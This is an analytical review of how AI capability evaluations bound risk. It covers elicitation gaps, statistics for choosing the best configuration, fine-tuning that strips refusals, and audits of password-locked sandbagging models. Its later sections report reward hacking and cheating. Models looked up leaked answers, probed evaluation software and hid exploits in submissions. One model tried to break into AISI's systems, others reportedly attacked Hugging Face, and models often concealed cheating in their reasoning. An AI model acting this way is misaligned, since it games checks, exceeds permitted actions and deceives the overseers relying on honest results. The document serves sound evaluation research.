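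The average shortfall is about 1/k, or half a level if k is 2. Gaps in the tests add to it. If no test covers levels 5 to 8, for example, a model at level 8 gets an estimate of 5 at most. An evaluator who knew k could turn the lower bound into a 95% upper limit by adding 3/k, because exp(−3) is about 5%. But Bova and colleagues expect the sensitivity of real tests to be hard to measure. They also assume that a test never detects more danger than exists, so their model leaves out lucky scores.

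Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. People can misuse only the capabilities they elicit, so an evaluation can assess that risk if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers. Evaluators have an advantage when only they can fine-tune the model or use a version that doesn't refuse. They lose it if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state, whose abilities are secret. They see no similar solution for a model that acts on its own, because it might deliberately underperform in tests or use abilities that no evaluator found.

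### What a finite number of tests can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability, relative to a family of tasks, as any quantity that depends only on how the model responds across the whole family. Examples are its average score in each of several settings and its failure rate in the worst of them. The evaluator asks a finite number of questions, and can choose each in light of earlier answers, then estimates the quantity. The test certifies the capability if, for every model in a given class, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The model stays fixed, and the evaluator can't retrain it or look inside it.

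Their main impossibility result is about counting the inputs on which a model fails. Wu and colleagues have wrong answers in mind, but the mathematics is the same for inputs that bring out a dangerous ability. Suppose there are 2^n possible inputs, and the evaluator makes T queries and wants the count to within M. If T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^n, no method succeeds two thirds of the time on every model, even when all the models are fairly simple circuits. The proof has four steps:

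1. Toss a coin. On heads, the model has no dangerous inputs. On tails, it has a block of 2M + 1 consecutive dangerous inputs at a random position.
2. The queries hit the block at most a quarter of the time. In all other cases, the evaluator sees only harmless answers, whichever way the coin fell.
3. She then has to report the same number for both models. The true counts are 0 and 2M + 1, so any number is off by more than M for at least one of them.
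4. She is therefore wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, which is more than a third.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, and a million queries can't reliably distinguish a model with no dangerous inputs from one with 270,000. Those 270,000 are about one in four million, so they hardly affect the model's average behaviour on random inputs, but an attacker who knows one can use it every time.

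The impossibility no longer applies if the evaluator knows enough about the model's structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Any incorrect parity function disagrees with the correct one on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random queries would miss the error about once in a million times. Nobody has shown that language models have a structure that would spread their dangerous abilities widely enough for random queries to find them.

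The positive result is about averages. Suppose the evaluator wants the model's average score in each of m environments, such as different groups of users. If the environments have no inputs in common, she needs on the order of m/ε² queries, even to estimate only the worst average. If they overlap, she can draw inputs from one shared distribution and reweight the results. An input three times as common in one environment as in the shared distribution counts three times towards that environment's average. The number of queries she needs is then on the order of

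(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where V measures how far the environments are from the best shared distribution. If V is small and δ is 5%, a thousand environments need only about twice as many queries as ten.

Elicitation probably benefits little from this saving. If each scaffold counts as an environment, different scaffolds give the model mostly different inputs, and the evaluator has to account for each one separately. The resulting guarantee covers only the scaffolds on her list. A fine-tuned model is a different model, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

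### A stand-in for the adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a blog post from the safety research group Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure for finding an upper bound and distinguishes two kinds. *Human-bounding* elicitation bounds what people could do with a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it, and it is the only kind that naming a human adversary helps with. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation bounds what the model might do unprompted once it is in use, for instance if it had been hiding its abilities during tests.

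To bound what people could do, the developer replaces the adversary with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the terrorists it represents, and its members are probably more skilled. Whether the bound holds then depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill, which people can investigate.

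A stand-in team that is only as able as each adversary is not enough, because the evaluator measures what the team achieved, which may be less than it could have achieved. By the earlier rule for longer searches, if 20 equally able outside groups search independently in the same way, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them finds a better configuration than the team did. The stand-in has to outmatch all the adversaries combined, as the 100 contractors do.

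Elicitation methods also improve over time, and Redwood doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community. It proposes repeating the evaluation regularly as scaffolds and training methods advance, so that each bound has to hold only until the next test. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

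In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strong attacker's results can bound a weaker attacker's. They took 65 versions of a small open model trained to forget hazardous biology and tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six tampering attacks that altered the model's weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack. For the unlearning method that scored highest overall at removing knowledge without damaging the model, the best prompt attack raised the score on a biology test from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The original model scored 70%.

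Fine-tuning these models would therefore have given an evaluator a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. But on the original model, whose capabilities had not been suppressed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Fine-tuning seems to be a good stand-in for prompting when training has suppressed a capability, but less reliable otherwise.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

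The fullest attempt at a bound of this kind came in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assume an adversary who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch.

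Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. They first rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High capability level, and in biology also with those of the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

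In biology, fine-tuning raised many of gpt-oss's scores substantially, partly by removing refusals. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on three of the four internal tests, and one point above it on the fourth. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model came close. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous.

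In cybersecurity, the gain on professional-level challenges was small enough to be noise, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Imitating a stronger model's successful runs didn't help, and no other method added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

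OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, even with what the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". The implied argument is that outsiders have worse methods than OpenAI and so wouldn't do much better. This argument treats OpenAI as a stand-in for the adversary, and it is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity.

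Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, made tool-use errors, abandoned promising approaches and guessed answers too early. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, some of these would count as spurious failures, which an evaluator should fix before treating a score as final. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data was limited, with no real-world examples of previously unknown flaws. The model card describes the biology tests as measuring "upper-bound capabilities" but the capture-the-flag scores as probably lower bounds.

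The adversary's budget is also loosely defined. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. That is within the adversary's budget, so if he can't train such a model from scratch, the obstacle must be largely expertise.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how far below them the model scored, or how much better an adversary would have to do to reach them.

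### Later evidence from cybersecurity

A year later, another group achieved a much larger improvement through fine-tuning. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a way to turn records of real software vulnerabilities into training tasks with automatic checks. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's successful runs raised an open Qwen 3.5 model's score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 29.6% to 58.1% with one hour per task. The teacher had followed written instructions for analysing vulnerabilities, but the fine-tuned model didn't need them.

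This doesn't refute OpenAI's estimate, because the model and the test were different. A newer model may learn more from the same training, and gpt-oss already had extensive general training in tool use. But the result weakens the argument that small gains at OpenAI imply small gains elsewhere. The data came from real vulnerabilities, which Wallace and colleagues had named as a gap in their own training set. Learning from successful runs also worked well here after failing at OpenAI. A team with weaker infrastructure may still do better if it has better data.

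### How open weights change the adversary

If a company retests a hosted model and finds a new danger, it can restrict access, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A bound on a model with published weights therefore has to hold for as long as anyone uses them, even as techniques improve and prices fall. If the cost of training halves every year, a fine-tune that costs $8 million at release will cost $1 million three years later.

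People can also share their work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tools and tricks for getting past refusals
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can fine-tune all of a model's weights and build agents around it
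- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's

If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user can download it. The maximum capability he can reach then includes everything that better-funded people have shared, at almost no cost to him. Those people need not intend any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model for its own research and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case, but it is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

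The framework, a voluntary guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, asks developers to put more effort into elicitation before making a model's weights public. It says they should measure what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and treat such worst-case tests as necessary. They should also test other modifications, such as merging the model with another or editing its weights directly, and retest after material changes to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

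Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests. This is true only for a specified adversary. A score from fine-tuning can be an upper estimate of what people can elicit with prompts alone, but it is a lower bound on what someone with better data or a larger budget than the evaluator can elicit.

Releasing a model in stages can give outside teams some time to try to beat the developer's estimate while the developer can still decide against publishing the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

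### A test of stated bounds

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can assess misuse if they outperform attackers, and Redwood Research bases its bound on the same condition. It is still disputed whether evaluators can know in advance that they meet it. They could find out by publishing a score with the adversary's skills, budget, access and time, and letting outside teams with the same resources try to beat it. The teams should use sample splitting so that a lucky result doesn't count as a better configuration.

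It would take several failed attempts to support a bound. If five comparable teams all fail, the 95% upper limit on another such team's chance of success is still 45%, and it takes 29 failures to bring that limit below 10%. Few organisations could pay for 29 attempts that each cost millions, but evaluators could pool results across many models and record how often their stated bounds held. If outsiders regularly beat the bounds with no more resources than the evaluators had assumed, the lower-bound view would be right even about misuse. If the bounds usually held, they would be useful for the named adversaries, though not for what a model might do unprompted.

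A direct test for gpt-oss would be to fine-tune it on data from real vulnerabilities, within Wallace and colleagues' budget, and repeat OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Matching o3 on the professional challenges would mean little, because OpenAI's fine-tuned model was already only three points behind. Completing the simulated network attacks unaided would matter much more, because no model in the 2025 study did so.

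## Whether luck or missed capability is the larger error

A reported maximum is too high for a given adversary if luck added more to it than the search missed, and too low if the search missed more. Researchers can estimate the luck with formulas and resampling. To estimate how much the search missed, they need cases where somebody found a better configuration for the same model or where they already knew what the model could do.

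### When a second team ran the same test

A 2025 blog post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that poor elicitation leads AI companies to underestimate their models. One of its examples is RE-Bench, METR's suite of research engineering tasks, where the solution given to the model at the start scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. According to the post, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of the suite and 0.21 from its predecessor, but METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor. The 0.30 gap between the two teams' scores for the predecessor was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

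Anthropic's safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a score of 0.2386 on four tasks and describes the gain over the predecessor as within the noise. It also warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differs. Part of the gap between this score and METR's 0.51 may come from how METR's agent used its time. The talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* describes splitting eight hours of computing time into separate 30-minute attempts and keeping the best one, which raised scores a lot. If the 0.51 comes from this method, the comparison is between the best of many short attempts and the result of Anthropic's procedure. The best attempt can still be a fair measure of capability, because someone who wants a faster program can time several versions and keep the fastest. But four tasks are too few to show how large the gap would be on others.

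The post's most striking example is the rise from 5% to 100% on one set of tests in Meta's CyberSecEval 2, which Barnett and Thiergart also cite. The second team was Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's security group Project Zero. Meta had shown the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without allowing the model to write out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason, gave it a code browser, Python and a debugger, and checked its answers automatically. They also reran the original prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of extra attempts. These are the average scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

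| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | New scaffold, 1 attempt | New scaffold, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

In the buffer overflow tests, the new scaffold gained 69 points on a single attempt, which is too much for luck to explain. Even with only 20 tests, two runs with the same true score would differ by more than about 31 points at most 5% of the time. Repeating the original prompt 20 times gained only 18 points, all from partial solutions.

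The memory corruption tests show how a rerun can exaggerate the gap. The original top score was 24%, and Glazunov and Brand first reported 76% with a new scaffold. They then noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended line of code that crashed the program on simple bad input. Without that line, the score fell to 55%. They had also improved crash detection, which raised the original prompt's score too. After both corrections, the new scaffold's advantage was 23 points with 20 attempts and 6 points with one.

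The gap also varied between models. Given 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% on the buffer overflow tests with the original prompt and 21% in the new scaffold. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% in the new scaffold, but 72% once Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, so their first version had missed most of what that model could do.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* also cites a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability, where the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. The increase came from a different definition of success, not from a better configuration. The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, so they show that the gap can be very large but not how often that happens. It also notes that the model Meta tested had no dangerous hacking ability even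 at the higher score.

### Changing only the scaffold or the prompt

Controlled comparisons are less prone to this bias towards striking cases. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* registered its hypotheses before collecting data, then tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The basic scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another had separate roles for planning, acting and rating the result, and the last wrote a full plan before carrying it out. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times.

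The largest difference was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with the basic scaffold and 84% with the three-role scaffold. These figures exclude 43 of the three-role scaffold's 258 runs, which a software fault ruined. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures, and about 23 if they would have succeeded as often as the basic scaffold's runs. The fault tended to occur after the software had removed older material from the model's context, which suggests that the excluded runs were long and perhaps involved harder questions, so the true difference is probably somewhat below 28 points.

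Even if three scaffolds were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would differ by luck. The study's confidence intervals imply that luck alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points for Opus on the harder questions, so most of its observed gap is real. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones, and luck alone would produce about 4. The study treats the 6-point gap as borderline evidence of a scaffold effect because its interval excludes zero. But the highest score minus the lowest can't be negative, so such an interval will nearly always exclude zero. When the study compares GPT-5.5's scaffolds in pairs, every interval includes zero.

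The basic scaffold also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. This makes it hard to tell how much the planning helped. The difference in tools matters less for the elicitation gap, because an adversary can change the tools as well as the planning.

An evaluator who ran only the basic scaffold on Opus would have missed at least 14 points on the harder questions. If she had run all three scaffolds and reported the highest score, luck would have added only about one point, because the two best scaffolds were nearly tied and their errors were correlated. More structure didn't always help. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% with the basic scaffold and 23% when it had to write a full plan first. The gap between scaffolds also didn't reliably shrink as models improved, since Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, had the largest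 gap on the harder questions.

A larger benchmark gives similar evidence. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so even the best of 100 equally good configurations with independent errors would gain only five or six points by luck.

Changing the prompt alone usually made less difference. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, which normally gives every model the same fixed prompt. It compared that prompt with four alternatives, including one that asked the model to reason step by step and two that used automatic optimisers to choose worked examples or instructions.

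Aali and colleagues found that each model's best prompting method beat the standard prompt by 2.3 to 5.0 points, averaged over the seven benchmarks. The optimisers selected prompts using validation data separate from the test questions, so luck in that search didn't inflate the test scores. But Aali and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best of the five methods. With 308 to 1,000 questions per benchmark, that choice would add at most about 0.8 points by luck if the methods were equally good.

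Nearly all of the gain for the three models without built-in reasoning came from letting them reason step by step. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 64.8% to 69.4%, and the best optimiser added only another 0.4 points. The optimisers added 0.2 points for GPT-4o and nothing for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In this study, as in CyberSecEval 2, adding something basic that the standard setup lacked mattered far more than refining the prompt afterwards.

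Some gaps are larger than the averages. On a medical calculation benchmark with 1,000 questions, Claude's score rose from 21.0% to 35.3%, while picking the best of five equally good methods would add less than two points by luck. The models' ranking also changed on three of the seven benchmarks, but on the medical one Claude overtook o3 Mini by only 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

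In the comparisons so far, nobody knew how much ability the better configuration still missed. Researchers can measure missed ability in a model they have trained to perform badly unless its input contains a password. They compare the performance an evaluator elicits without the password to the model's performance with it. Greenblatt and colleagues used such *password-locked* models in 2024.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Another team had to identify those two, first with 160 hours when it could not train the models, then with 80 hours when it could. Of the two, the model code-named Cedar hid its ability on many kinds of task, while Oak hid it only on hacking challenges. The table shows how much of the hidden ability each method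 recovered, including results from after the contest.

| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Gained less than some honest models did | Gained 8 points, where the password gave 13 |
| Fine-tuning on one correct solution to the same kind of task | Recovered everything | Recovered everything and gained 35 points |
| Fine-tuning on a different kind of task | Recovered much of it | Ineffective |
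| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain |

Prompting misled the evaluators. Before they could train the models, they wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five they would deploy. Oak's 8-point gain may not show that prompting recovered any capability. The team had at least sixteen system prompts. If it tried sixteen equally good ones on the hacking suite's 78 challenges, and the success rate was near 30%, the best would score 6 to 9 points above average by luck, depending on how correlated their errors were.

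Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the models' internal activity, a crude form of steering. They judged that this might have come close to fine-tuning with great effort, but it also raised the scores of honest models. For now, they recommend fine-tuning on the same kind of task as the test, since a single correct example was enough.

Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by far more than the password did, so the score with the password was not the highest the model could reach. Fine-tuning also raised honest models' scores by up to 10 points on some tests, and by much more on tic-tac-toe, where the example showed a sequence of moves that always won. These gains may include luck, because the team trained for many passes over the example and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation itself. On 100 questions with a success rate near 50%, picking the best of ten equally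 good versions would add 5 to 8 points. That could account for much of a 10-point gain, but not a 35-point gain.

The results agree with those of Che and colleagues, whose fine-tuning recovered far more suppressed knowledge than their prompts did. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. Their two underperforming models also came from the same base model, so the experiment can't show how often fine-tuning would fail.

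### The break-even gap

The table gives the break-even gap, which is the elicitation gap at which the error from missed capability exactly cancels the error from luck. The figures are in percentage points, for true scores that average 30% and one run per task.

| Search | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equally good configurations, independent errors | 19.1 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
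| 20 equally good configurations, error correlation 0.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 equally good configurations, independent errors | 25.7 | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| 20 configurations whose true scores vary by 10 points (standard deviation), independent errors | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The first three rows use the inflation formula for equally good configurations. The last row is the expected reported maximum minus the expected searched maximum, m(K) × (√(σ² + τ²) − τ), where σ is the standard error of a score and τ is the spread of the true scores. It is much lower because a configuration that is really better tends to get the top score without much luck.

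Suppose an evaluator tries twenty small variations of a basic scaffold and misses a different scaffold that would add 14 points, the lower estimate for Opus. On 100 tasks, luck adds at most 8.6 points on average, so the reported score is too low, but on 20 tasks with independent errors, luck adds 19 points and the score is too high. If the missed gain were only about 4 points, a typical gap for the HELM prompts, it would outweigh luck only on the 500-task suite, or on a smaller one where the configurations differed a lot.

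These figures are averages, and luck varies from one search to the next. With twenty equally good configurations and independent errors, the gap would have to be about 29 points on 20 tasks, 13 on 100 and 6 on 500 for the reported score to be too low in 95% of searches. The 69-point gain on the buffer overflow tests would exceed all three thresholds.

A model that rarely succeeds can look much more capable on a small suite. If twenty configurations each have a true score of 5% and their errors are independent, the best score on 20 tasks averages about 16%. The break-even gap is then 11 points, so even if an adversary tripled the true score to 15%, the best measured score would still be higher on average. With 500 tasks, the gap would be less than 2 points.

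Missed capability is likely to be the larger error when the search omitted something basic, such as reasoning, suitable tools or fine-tuning, or when the evaluator tried only one or two configurations. Luck is likely to be the larger error when the evaluator included these basics and then picked the best of many similar variations on a small test suite. Many dangerous-capability tests combine a small suite with an incomplete search, so evaluators cannot assume that either error is small.

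### Measuring both errors in one case

An evaluator can compare the two errors directly if she has fresh tasks and a second team:

1. Freeze the configuration that produced the reported maximum.
2. Give another team the same model, along with the adversary's budget, skills and type of access. Let it search on development tasks and freeze its best configuration.
3. Run both configurations on the same fresh tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same grader.
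4. Subtract the original winner's fresh score from the reported maximum to estimate the luck.
5. Subtract the original winner's fresh score from the second team's score to estimate the missed capability.

Suppose the report gave a maximum of 42%, the original winner scores 31% on fresh tasks, and the second team scores 50%. Luck added about 11 points to the reported score and the search missed about 19 points of capability, so the reported maximum was 8 points too low for an adversary like the second team. Keeping the attempts and grading the same for both prevents the kind of exaggeration seen in the memory corruption tests.

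The number of fresh tasks determines how small a difference the evaluator can detect. If the two configurations disagree on 30% of independent tasks, she needs about 110 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,500 for a 4-point difference. Most teams could therefore detect the effect of a missing tool but not that of a slightly better prompt.

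Before hiring a second team, an evaluator can run one very different scaffold and fine-tune the model on a correct solution. If either raises the score on held-out tasks by 20 points, lowering the original maximum to correct for luck would make it a less accurate estimate of what an adversary who can do the same could achieve.

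## Whether the highest scores are real successes

A score can hold up on new tasks and still be wrong if the grader passes failed work. The unintended line of code in Glazunov and Brand's memory corruption tests was one such fault. Searching for the highest score favours configurations that trigger these faults. The top-scoring configuration may have exploited a flaw in the grader, found a leaked answer or made a lucky guess, and its score will hold up on new tasks that have the same fault.

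### A 1% error rate over fifty attempts

Let s be the chance that an attempt really succeeds, and f the chance that the grader passes a failed attempt. Then

share of attempts that pass = s + (1 − s) × f

False passes barely change an average. If s is 30% and f is 1%, the average score is 30.7%. But false passes add up quickly when a task counts as solved if any attempt passes, whether the attempts come from one configuration or the whole search. For a task the model can't do at all, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k, which is the earlier pass@k formula with f in place of s.

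| Failed attempts that the grader passes | Average score | At least one pass in 10 attempts | At least one pass in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |

If graders wrongly pass 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do any of the 50 tasks in a suite would appear to solve about 20 of them at pass@50. This assumes that every failed attempt has the same chance of passing. If instead all the errors come from one task in a hundred, whose grader passes everything, pass@50 stays at 1%.

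Real tests probably fall between these extremes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected at least 200 answers to each of a set of short programming problems, then ran the answers that passed the original tests through a much larger set of hidden tests. The answers that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, and weaker models produced more such answers.

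The share of passes that are real on a given task doesn't depend on how many attempts the model makes. If each attempt has a probability s of really succeeding, and a failed attempt has a probability f of passing anyway, that share is s / (s + (1 − s) × f). With f at 1%, it is 98% if s is 30%, about half if s is 1%, and 9% if s is 0.1%. False passes therefore matter most when successes are rare, as they often are in dangerous-capability tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt performance even with unlimited retries. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

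### How a search selects for faults

Suppose one configuration has a true score of 40% and the grader passes 1% of its failures, so its measured score averages 40.6%. Another has a true score of 30% but exploits a loophole that gets 20% of its failures passed, so its measured score averages 44%. The evaluator picks the second, and testing on more tasks only makes her more certain of the wrong choice. Sample splitting and the intervals for selected winners don't help, because they correct for chance and this error recurs in every sample. She reports a score 14 points above the winner's true score and passes over the better configuration.

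Configurations differ in how often they lead to *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's 2025 results for several prompts on one task. The model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

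A model may also find more leaks with a stronger scaffold. The technology news site The Decoder reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 reached answers by unintended routes in 0.87% of cases when several agents worked together and 0.24% when one worked alone. The group also scored almost three points higher, so leaks explain only a small part of its lead.

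A Berkeley team built an agent to exploit benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks and at least 73% on the other two without solving a single task. An automated search that rewards only the score could find similar methods.

### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to the goal. The term doesn't imply an intent to deceive. AISI studied five models on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat even though none of the prompts told them to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

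The table uses the rates in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The last column is calculated assuming independent runs and the same rate on every task.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Chance of at least one such run in ten |
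|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 56% |

Most of these attempts may have failed, so the rates don't measure how much cheating would raise a score. But because models sometimes try to cheat, an evaluator who counts the best of ten runs has more to check than one who reports an average. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating.

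AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each run's full record of reasoning and actions, called a *transcript*, and label any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases they had found by hand. That estimate may be too low, because cheating that people notice is probably also easier for a monitor to detect. AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

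Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

For published capability results, AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, but both the monitor and the staff could have missed some cheating. AISI warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve, and that pressure to finish quickly may leave too little time for checking.

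A security alert revealed one case. AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

### Leaked answers and loopholes elsewhere

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts in 2025 and found similar problems. The Cybench benchmark uses hacking challenges from past competitions, many of which have solutions online. GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. Models also often tried to guess the secret string, but never succeeded.

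In another test, CVE-Bench, models had to exploit a particular software flaw to cause a visible effect on a server. GPT-4o was supposed to trap the server in an endless loop, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. Several models found the same loopholes, so an evaluator who tried to confirm such a result with another model or prompt would have repeated the error.

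Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but it can account for most of a score. Rogero cites a June 2026 review in which the coding company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful fixes as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution. Claude may still have been able to solve some of those problems without looking up the answer.

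### How to score a run that cheated

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in two attempts, fails honestly in three and passes the other five by cheating. Its score is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. Discarding them is fair only if the model, without cheating, would have succeeded as often in those five runs as in the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 40% is too high.

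This choice explains the gap between METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours and more than 270 hours. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the answer. Discarding the runs in which it cheated gave an estimate of 71 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

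Rerunning the affected tasks with the leak closed gives a more accurate score than counting them all as successes or all as failures. After Anthropic improved its detection, it flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from the group of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. It blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, and eight answers were still correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 flagged answers were still correct after the rerun.

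Some cheating shows more ability than completing the task would have. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. The attack is strong evidence of hacking ability, so an evaluator should record it separately, even though the right score for the assigned task may be zero.

### Checking a winning score

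Reading every transcript by hand takes too long for a large search. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a way to narrow the work:

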